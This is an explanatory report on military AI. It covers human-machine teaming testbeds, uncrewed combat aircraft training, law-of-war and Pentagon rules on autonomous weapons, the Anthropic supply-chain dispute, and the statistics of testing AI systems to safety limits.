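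Software updates can also undo what people have learned. Suppose an image recogniser misidentifies 100 of every 1,000 vehicles, and all 100 are parked in shadow. An operator who has used it for months double-checks anything in shadow and catches 90 of the mistakes, so 10 get through. The developer then installs a version that misidentifies only 40 in every 1,000, all in bright sunlight. The operator goes on checking the shadows and may miss all 40, so four times as many mistakes get through even though the recogniser makes fewer than half as many.

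Updates on this scale are likely, given how heavily developers revised the X-62A's software during its flight tests.

### Proposals and testbeds

Loper and Sitterle want LVC to treat AI as a third kind of participant, separate from people and equipment. Each box in the table above would get a second version with real AI, so planners could run the same mission with and without the AI and compare the results. They say the foundational studies and pilot projects for this still need to be developed.

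Two years later, Loper and colleagues at the Georgia Tech Research Institute described a possible exercise in *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation* (Holland, Whitaker and colleagues, 2025). A swarm of drones and a group of human analysts search for a terrorist leader. A drone flags what may be clothing at the mouth of a cave for an analyst to check. Then the organisers simulate a helicopter crash, and both the swarm and the analysts must split up, some to look for survivors and the rest to continue the hunt.

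The crash is the most useful part of the scenario because it tests whether people and machines can divide the work again after the plan collapses, which testing either alone wouldn't show. But nobody in the scenario jams the drones or tries to fool them, and Holland and colleagues report no trial of the scenario. They ask simulation organisations to develop measures of trust, situational awareness and mission success for human-machine teams. They also warn that poorly validated simulations can teach bad habits, and that trainees may lose track of which participants are real.

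Laboratory testbeds are smaller and cheaper than LVC exercises. Walsh and colleagues designed one around a drone operator's station. Software would score how well the trainee's choices matched the commander's intent, from 0 to 1, and instructors would also rate the match by observation. An eye tracker would estimate how busy the trainee was, so that the AI could wait for a less busy moment to give advice. They predicted that people would do better with the AI than without it, but theirs was a concept paper with no results.

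The consultancy Sonalysts looked for a testbed it could use and didn't find one. Its researchers had first surveyed scientists and military experts, who wanted teams of 6 to 12 in which people and AI agents could swap roles. They then examined 19 existing testbeds, as McCarthy and Asiala (2023), in *Defining a Research Testbed for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Research*, explain, and rejected even the five that scored best:

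| Testbed | Task | Reason for rejection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASIST Saturn+ | Urban search and rescue in the game Minecraft | No support for AI teammates |
| ASIST Dragon | Bomb disposal | No support for AI teammates |
| Black Horizon | Controlling satellites | Too little teamwork |
| BW4T | Fetching blocks from a maze in a set order | Security problems |
| SABRE | Finding hidden weapons in a virtual city without losing the residents' goodwill | Not open source |

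Some of these reasons are specific to Sonalysts' needs, and BW4T did let people and agents work together. But McCarthy and Asiala found no testbed that the whole field had adopted, since each laboratory tended to build its own. That makes it hard to compare findings between laboratories, and even harder to apply them to a squadron. Sonalysts responded by designing another testbed, a search-and-recovery mission in outer space.

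### Humans as handlers

Armed forces have long worked with dogs, which, like AI, act on their own and occasionally disobey. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) uses this relationship as the model for people who work with AI that nobody can fully explain. Wood would call these people "handlers" rather than "users".

Drawing on research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, Wood separates trust in performance (is it capable and reliable?) from moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?). A targeting system that hit vehicles every time but took no account of nearby civilians would deserve trust in its performance but not moral trust. Wood argues that neither kind depends on knowing how the system works internally. People trust each other without reading minds, and a dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why dogs behave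 as they do. Wood attributes this trust to familiarity, but concedes that predicting behaviour also takes some technical knowledge.

Handlers should therefore start work long before the AI reaches their unit. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it into making more. In the field, they could refuse to use it if they thought it might harm civilians, and they would be responsible for the results. Afterwards they would help with repairs and have a say in any retraining. Wood fairly complains that most discussion of human-machine teams assumes the AI arrives already trained. The proposal is a sketch, though, and includes no experiment showing that handlers predict an AI system's failures better than ordinary operators do.

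Wood says AI differs from dogs in several ways. A fault in networked software can spread to many vehicles at once. AI's mistakes come from bad data, programming errors or enemy interference rather than from fear or excitement, as a dog's do. Attachment is also a problem because machines are supposed to be expendable. One American soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. Wood proposes pairing the handler with the software and loading it into whichever aircraft or vehicle is available, so that losing the vehicle doesn't mean losing the partner.

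This may help with attachment, but it makes the handler depend entirely on the software staying the same. A dog's temperament changes slowly enough for its handler to notice, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight. If the handler is responsible for what the AI does, it seems unfair and unsafe to deploy them together before the handler has had time to learn the new version. Pilots retrain when they move to a different type of aircraft, and a large update to an AI wingman arguably calls for similar retraining. The developer could list the situations in which the two versions behave differently, and crews could practise those in a simulator before the new version flies.

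Copying has an advantage that dogs can't offer. Suppose an update introduces an error that appears in one sortie out of 50. A pilot who flies 20 practice sorties has only about a one in three chance of seeing it:

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

If 30 pilots each fly 20 sorties with identical software and share what they see, they should encounter a fault that appears once in 50 sorties about 12 times. Experience with one copy of a model applies to every other copy in the same conditions, whereas a dog handler learns little about the next dog from working with one. A force that modeled its AI training on dog handling would therefore put a lot of effort into shared error reports and rely less on any one person's instincts. Using identical copies also helps the enemy, since a trick that works on one aircraft should work on all of them.

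Instinct is also limited here because a recogniser can be wrong without showing any sign of doubt, whereas a nervous dog usually looks nervous. Handlers also can't watch most of the training, because it involves far too many simulated fights. They could watch a sample, but they would probably learn more from trying to break the system than from watching it succeed.

### Units that train with uncrewed aircraft

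The US Air Force already has something close to a handler unit. Its Experimental Operations Unit, based in Nevada, is learning to use Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters from around the end of the decade. The U.S. Air Force release *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes the aim as early, operator-led experiments that will shape tactics.

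In that April exercise, airmen flew one of the two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A, every day from a simulated forward base. They did the checks before and after flight, loaded weapons and gave the aircraft its tasks. Anduril said a handful of maintainers with a few days' training were enough to keep it flying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. That is encouraging for logistics, but people who can learn a checklist in a few days probably can't learn how an AI pilot goes wrong in that time.

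The unit then flew CCAs alongside crewed aircraft in July (The Aviationist, *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB*, 2026). An F-22 pilot first controlled a YFQ-44A from the air only in early October (D'Urso, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, 2026). Several CCAs flew in formation for the first time in November, using Shield AI's Hivemind software to practise long-range air combat (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026).

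On 3 December, news came that four CCAs had flown from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had said beforehand that pilots come to trust the aircraft through small steps like this. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that he also expected to learn whether the radio works and whether the "target" button does what it should. These are basic questions about aircraft the Air Force has already ordered into production, with a goal of at least 500 by 2032.

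The Marine Corps has been training with smaller drones. In May, Marines launched an attack drone from the ground and passed control of it to operators in a helicopter miles away (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center*). A person flew the drone throughout, so the test covered handing control from one person to another. In August, the 2nd Marine Division finished several days of training with reconnaissance and attack drones from Perennial Autonomy (Singsit, 2026, *US Marines test Perennial Autonomy drones for recon and attack*), far less time than a dog and its handler spend working together.

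Workload is the problem senior officers raise most openly. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, from the Air Force's acquisition office, warned in December that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the aircraft are connected. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight CCAs for each crewed fighter (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). A dog handler normally works with one dog, but someone directing eight aircraft while flying a ninth won't have much attention left to notice that one of them seems to be behaving oddly.

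Live practice is also hard to arrange. The Federal Aviation Administration restricts where and when uncrewed aircraft may fly, even military ones. Jamming is hard to practice because a jammer strong enough to block a drone's satellite navigation can also affect airliners and emergency services nearby. In a simulator, an instructor can cut the radio link repeatedly without endangering anyone. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, argued in July that operators will "accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises. Cropsey also wants crews to make their mistakes in a virtual world first. The trust they gain there will be deserved only if the simulator runs the same version of the software as the aircraft and feeds that software inputs poor enough to make it fail.

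## Which safety rules limit the use of AI in battle?

International law binds every armed force that uses AI in battle. In the United States, the Pentagon adds its own policy and engineering standards, and AI suppliers write limits into their contracts. How much a rule restricts the use of AI depends largely on who can relax it.

| Source of the rule | Main example | Whom it binds | Who can relax it |
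| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Duties to spare civilians | All states and their forces | States, by agreeing new law; no commander can |
| Department policy | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The US military and the Pentagon's civilian staff | The Pentagon's leaders |
| Engineering standard | MIL-STD-882E on system safety | Programmes and contractors whose contracts cite it | Programme managers can tailor it, and officials can accept the remaining risk |
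| Supplier's terms | Anthropic's limits on its model Claude | Customers who sign the contract | The supplier, though a customer can also buy elsewhere |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for a weapon that uses AI, so someone has to decide in each case how accurate the weapon must be.

### The law of war

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm its planners expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check that a target is military, and calling off the attack if it turns out not to be. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding.

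The duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, who must judge each attack in its own setting. The same software can therefore be lawful to use in one place and unlawful in another. For example, an image recogniser might flag 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flag 5% of other vehicles. In a desert column of 100 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian trucks, more than 99% of its flags would be right. In a town with 5 armoured vehicles among 1,000 vehicles, it would flag about 5 armoured vehicles and 50 others, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. A commander who let it choose targets in the town could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution.

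Proportionality is even harder to build into software. Under the law, how much civilian harm is acceptable depends on the military advantage, and reasonable commanders disagree about how much is too much. A training reward that subtracts the same penalty for every civilian killed leaves out that judgment.

Article 36 of the 1977 treaty requires states to check, before they adopt a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon also reviews its weapons, under its own policy. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Firing tests answer most of these questions for a rifle, but to review a learned system, the lawyers need to know how it behaves in the places where troops will use it. The quality of the testing therefore limits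 the quality of their review.

Legal review has other gaps. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. A recogniser that only advises an operator may not count as a weapon, so it may not be reviewed. And if the developer retrains the model after the review, the lawyers have approved only the earlier version.

### What the UN talks produced

Many governments want a treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. They have pursued it through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In August the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand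 and Panama then proposed opening negotiations.

After a week of talks in Geneva, states agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). More than 100 states had been pushing for new law, but the stronger mandate failed after an all-night session because of Russian objections, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Activists blamed the United States as well. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty.

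The talks did not change the legal duties of armed forces. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside these talks, as an earlier group did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But Russia, China and the United States, which are among the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons, never joined the landmine treaty.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends out a weapon to destroy any armoured vehicle in a certain valley within the next hour has arguably exercised judgment, even though the weapon picks the vehicles.

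The weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further instructions. Testers have to show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. Senior officials have to approve it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first and its head of acquisition for the second.

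Some weapons skip this senior review, although they still need testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment

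The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review.

A weapon that uses an image recogniser needs the senior review if it fires by itself at vehicles on an enemy road, but not if an operator selects every target. The directive doesn't cover a headquarters' planning agent, because the agent isn't a weapon. This seems like a gap, since the agent's plans could determine where weapons go and what they look for.

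The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite the directive without a vote, but since late 2023 Congress has required them to report any change within 30 days. They are also under some pressure to clarify it. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon is pushing AI into more weapons while nobody can agree on which ones count as autonomous. Tan favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

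### The 2026 proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced S.4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, which would turn much of the directive into law if passed. The bill copies long passages of the directive, including the two rounds of senior approval, and tightens several of them.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | S.4697 |
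| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control | "Appropriate levels" of human judgment | A designated commander has "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" |
| Defending bases and crewed vehicles | No senior review | Senior review if the weapon covers densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure |
| Testing | Realistic conditions and an adaptive enemy | The same, plus realistic civilian behaviour and cyber tests every quarter |

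The bill would also create a central store of reports on failures and unintended behaviour, which could help units learn from each other's experience with the same model.

Parts of the bill are weakly drafted. It defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could mean a general far from the fighting, who couldn't exercise "ultimate" control over individual attacks. The bill defines a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself, but it also allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify potential targets. An image recogniser built into a weapon could therefore fit both definitions, only one of which requires a senior review. The bill also makes it optional to test whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment, although the senior officials would have to confirm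 that the weapon's interfaces and training allow for that judgment.

The directive has long barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets when they lose contact, and the bill would extend this rule to autonomous weapons. This is a harder choice because the rule would make civilians safer from a weapon that nobody can recall, but would also let an enemy stop a learned pilot from choosing new targets just by jamming its radio. Armed forces want autonomy partly because they expect jamming, so they would probably oppose this clause strongly.

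The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Proposals like this are not binding unless Congress passes them. If it does, it usually includes them in the defence authorisation act, which it passes every year to set military policy. In October the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to put robust limits in the act for fiscal 2027.

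### How MIL-STD-882E rates a risk

In American weapons programmes, MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety, sets out how thoroughly engineers should check a piece of software. Law and policy don't specify this. The standard covers unintended death, injury and damage, such as a strike that hits a school bus by mistake, but not the intentional killing of an enemy tank crew.

Engineers list the hazards and rate the worst credible result of each one. A catastrophic result means a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical, marginal and negligible results are progressively milder. Engineers then estimate how likely the accident is over the life of one item, such as one drone, and combine the two ratings into a level of risk. The numerical ranges below are the standard's examples, which a programme may adapt.

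| Chance over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

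Engineers then try to reduce the risk, preferably by removing the hazard from the design. If they can't, they add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training only as a last resort. Someone has to accept whatever risk is left. A programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, but a serious one goes to the executive above them and a high one to the head of acquisition for the whole service.

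Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 vehicles in its life and its recogniser wrongly flags 45 trucks and buses. An operator checks every flag but wrongly approves one in 50 of the bad ones. If those mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is

$$1 - 0.98^{45} \approx 0.60$$

A strike that kills people is catastrophic, and a 60% chance counts as frequent, so the risk is high. To bring it down to "serious", the operator would have to wrongly approve fewer than about one bad flag in 45,000. No operator is that careful, so the engineers would need a better recogniser or a different kind of barrier, such as a lock that prevents firing outside a set area. Otherwise, the service's head of acquisition would have to accept the high risk.

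### The same recogniser, classified twice

The example assumes that someone knows how often the recogniser is wrong. According to the standard, such probabilities are hard to estimate for software and can't come from historical data alone. For software, the standard therefore uses a matrix that replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. This matrix gives a criticality level from 1, the most demanding, to 5. The table shows the levels for software whose failure could kill someone.

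| Control category | What the software does | Criticality level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that a person or another system must complete, or information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
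| Influential | Gives safety-related information for decisions, but nobody has to act to prevent an accident | 3 |
| No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor gives safety-related information | 5 |

At level 1, engineers have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Level 2 drops the code analysis, and level 3 drops the design analysis too. Level 4, which applies to less severe accidents, requires only safety testing. A programme that skips the level 1 work has to record a high risk and have someone senior enough accept it.

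If the recogniser only advises an operator, who watches the video and decides whether to fire, a wrongly flagged bus is safe as long as the operator does nothing. The software is therefore influential, at level 3. A stricter engineer could argue that the flag is critical information for a decision to kill. The recogniser would then be at level 2 if it had several independent safeguards, such as a second sensor and a check against the known positions of friendly troops. Without those safeguards, even level 2 is hard to justify.

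Suppose the same recogniser triggers a missile, and no one can stop it in time. The software is then classed as autonomous, at level 1. If the designers add an abort button and enough time to use it, the software becomes semi-autonomous but stays at level 1. This seems sensible, because a misidentified bus will be hit unless somebody acts. The recogniser has the same weights and error rate in every version, but the amount of checking depends on what the designers connect it to.

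The extra work at the higher levels suits ordinary software better than learned software. Moving from level 3 to level 1 adds an analysis of the design and code, but analysing the training images would probably be more useful for an image recogniser. In *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts*, Schumeg (2022) of the Army's weapons laboratory similarly says that these levels of rigour need adapting for AI and that certifying training data will require new methods.

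### Does the standard reach human-machine teams?

*Beyond Human Error*, a project description from CRUSER, the US Naval Postgraduate School's robotics consortium, argues that current assurance methods such as MIL-STD-882E don't settle who is responsible for what a machine does, or for what a person and a machine do together. Commanders who remain responsible for a system they can't trust will avoid it, however capable it is. The project description also says that no existing method links the behaviour wanted from a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify, particularly when people are part of the system.

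They may have in mind, for example, a commander who wants a guarantee that the team never attacks a vehicle unless the operator has examined it independently. Engineers can verify that the software waits for a button press, but the press doesn't show that the operator examined anything. The level 3 rating for the advisory recogniser has the same weakness. It depends on the operator being a real barrier, but the operator looks at the same video as the software, with a box already drawn around the bus.

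The project description is short and gives no case of an accident that the standard failed to prevent. Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that it already counts human error among the causes of hazards. Schumeg's slides suggest a milder remedy than replacing the existing methods, adding measures for the level of autonomy and for interactions with the people supervising it. That might work if programmes measured how often operators catch a recogniser's mistakes and repeated the measurement after every update. The standard allows this, but its software categories don't depend on the results. The Naval Postgraduate School team hopes its work will contribute to a future edition, MIL-STD-882F, and to guidance for approvals under Directive 3000.09.

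### Suppliers' terms and the Anthropic dispute

A supplier can also limit how customers use its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

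In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in the Pentagon's AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave the company three days to accept. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds.

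Anthropic's case for the weapons limit was mostly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

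The Pentagon argued that suppliers should not control how it uses AI. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's safeguards and weights. Michael also said that a company executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

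Both concerns are reasonable, and they conflict less than the dispute suggested. A use can be lawful in principle but beyond what the software does well. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare in effect described Claude's operating envelope, the conditions in which it works reliably, as judged by the people who had trained and tested it. Removing the clause doesn't make the model more accurate, so the Pentagon's own testers would have to find out where it fails. But a commander can't plan around a system that might be withdrawn mid-operation. An agreed envelope backed by test results, with guaranteed service inside it, might have met much of both sides' needs.

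The terms were also a weak safeguard. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The terms would have protected people from autonomous weapons only if the Pentagon followed them.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. On 27 August the district court in California set aside the designation made under one law. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and noted that the Pentagon now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation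 by two votes to one on 25 September.

The appeals court relied on a broader law from 2018 that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product so that it fails to work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinion. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble motives but held that motives didn't matter. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI "trapped in amber". The point about updates is fair, but it applies to every company that supplies the Pentagon with a model. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering deliberate subversion. She warned that the next supplier would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national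 security.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court is likely to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

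## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882E both require testing, but neither sets a maximum error rate for a weapon that uses AI. Once officials choose a limit, a short calculation gives the smallest number of trials that could show a weapon meets it. Armed forces often cannot afford that many trials, and the calculation depends on assumptions that do not hold in war.

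### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the learned pilot endangers a friendly aircraft on a fraction $p$ of its sorties. If the sorties are independent, the chance that it completes $n$ of them without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Testers want enough clean sorties that a dangerous pilot would be unlikely to get through them by luck. By convention, "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less, so they need

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{which means} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

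When $p$ is small, this comes to roughly $3/p$. A limit of one failure in 100 sorties requires 299 sorties without a failure, and a limit of one in 1,000 requires 2,995. Statisticians call the result 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. This means that a pilot whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that a pilot that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

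For equipment that runs continuously, testers count hours. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of running $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per million hours therefore takes about three million hours of testing without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly day and night for 342 years to accumulate that many hours, and a fleet of 500 would need 250 days.

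A single failure raises the total by almost 60%. Testers who allow for one failure need enough trials that a dangerous system would be unlikely to have either none or one:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

| Limit on failures | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 per million hours | 3.0 million hours | 4.7 million hours |

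Testers have to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. If they plan 299 sorties with no failures allowed, but see one and extend the test to 473 sorties with no more allowed, they give the pilot a second chance to pass. A pilot that fails on average once in 100 sorties would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If engineers fix the fault instead, they have changed the system, and testers have to start counting sorties again from zero.

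A good system can also fail to meet this rule. A pilot that fails on average once in 1,000 sorties has a failure rate ten times lower than a limit of one in 100, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 sorties.

These numbers make some of the probability bands in MIL-STD-882E look optimistic. The standard's example for a "remote" accident is a chance below 1 in 1,000 over the life of one item. To show this for a drone by trials alone, testers would have to run 2,995 drones through their whole lives without an accident, which might use up the entire fleet.

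### What the rule assumes

The rule works only if the trials are independent, match the conditions of use, and all involve the same system.

Trials on a test range are seldom independent. Suppose a drone films 300 vehicles, 50 at each of six sites, and the image recogniser makes no mistakes. If its errors depend mainly on the background, it will tend to get all the vehicles at a site right or all of them wrong. In the extreme case the test amounts to six trials rather than 300, and six clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 39%. Flying over the same six sites again would add little evidence.

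An enemy that adapts makes the conditions of use differ from those in the trials. Suppose one pattern of camouflage netting always defeats the recogniser, but only one vehicle in 50,000 carries it during trials. A test of 2,995 vehicles has about a 6% chance of including the pattern at all. After the enemy discovers that the pattern works, every vehicle may carry it.

After a software update, the system is no longer the one that was tested. A developer who retrains the recogniser every month would, strictly, need 2,995 new trials every month. The problem is worse for systems that keep learning in the field. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. The vehicle may then avoid dirt roads too, so earlier trials are no longer a reliable guide to how it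 will behave.

The same guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which let testers give some weight to earlier evidence. If they counted each clean sortie by the previous version as half a sortie, 400 old sorties would count as 200, and meeting a limit of one in 100 would take only 99 new clean sorties. But someone has to choose the weight, and one half is hard to defend for a retrained network, because nobody can tell from its parameters how much its behaviour has changed.

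### Why the Air Force's process doesn't suit AI

The US Air Force built its test process for aircraft that eventually stop changing. A new aircraft goes through developmental and then operational testing, and it goes back for more work if it fails. Some years after it enters service, the Air Force declares it fully capable, and testing is complete.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that this process has worked for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI. A fielded model will meet conditions that its training data left out, so developers have to keep retraining it and testers have to keep retesting it. This makes developmental and operational testing harder to separate. The report also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for this retraining and retesting.

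Retraining also depends on data from the field. Some self-driving car developers record the moments when the software and the driver disagree, and use them to improve the next version. Military aircraft would need similar recorders, but units near the front may not have the bandwidth to send the data back. The committee knew of no commercial product that met the Air Force's needs, although it thought the Air Force was no further behind than most government agencies.

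An official from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, told the committee that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were not enough for AI and that it had nothing equivalent to replace them. DOT&E recommended testing every substantive update to a safety-critical or mission-critical system under operational conditions before fielding the update, and the committee agreed. This could be a shorter test, perhaps in simulation, and its length would depend on how much had changed.

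The size of a change to a learned model is a poor guide to how much retesting it needs, because a small amount of new training data can change behaviour in situations that seem unrelated. Scaling retesting to the size of the change is sensible for ordinary software, where engineers can see which parts they have altered. For a learned model, testers could at least rerun every scenario that has ever caused a failure and then add new ones.

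### The rules in DoDM 5000.101

In 2023 the committee complained that DOT&E had not published any formal guidance on testing AI. DOT&E did so in December 2024 with DoD Manual 5000.101. The Department of Defense distinguishes four kinds of dataset in it:

| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checks how learning is going and tunes the training settings | Yes |
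| Test | Measures the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes, so that developers and testers evaluate it consistently |
| Independent test | Measures how the model is likely to perform in operations | No |

Developers can overestimate a system's accuracy if they use the same test data to choose between versions, even if they never train on that data. Suppose they build 20 versions of a recogniser, each right 90% of the time, and test them all on the same 300 images. Some versions will score higher than others by luck, and the best will typically score about 93%. If the developers pick that version and report 93%, they overstate its accuracy by three points. On images they have never used, it would score about 90%.

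The independent test set must not share any items with the other three sets. It has to represent operations realistically, draw on existing scenarios such as the Pentagon's planning scenarios, and include faulty inputs and kinds of examples missing from the training data. Testers may also add to it over time, which is useful because developers learn a little about a hidden dataset each time they see their model's score on it.

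Read literally, the ban on shared items would still allow one frame of a drone video to go into the training set and the next frame into the independent set, because they are different items. A recogniser that had memorised the training frame would do well on the other. Testers can prevent this by keeping whole flights or whole locations out of the training data. Secrecy doesn't help if the enemy has misled the people who collected both datasets.

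Testing against hidden data is practical. On Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI, one contractor's tools cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours, according to the National Academies. But such tools mostly measure the accuracy of image recognisers in isolation, so they do not show how the whole weapon and its crew will perform.

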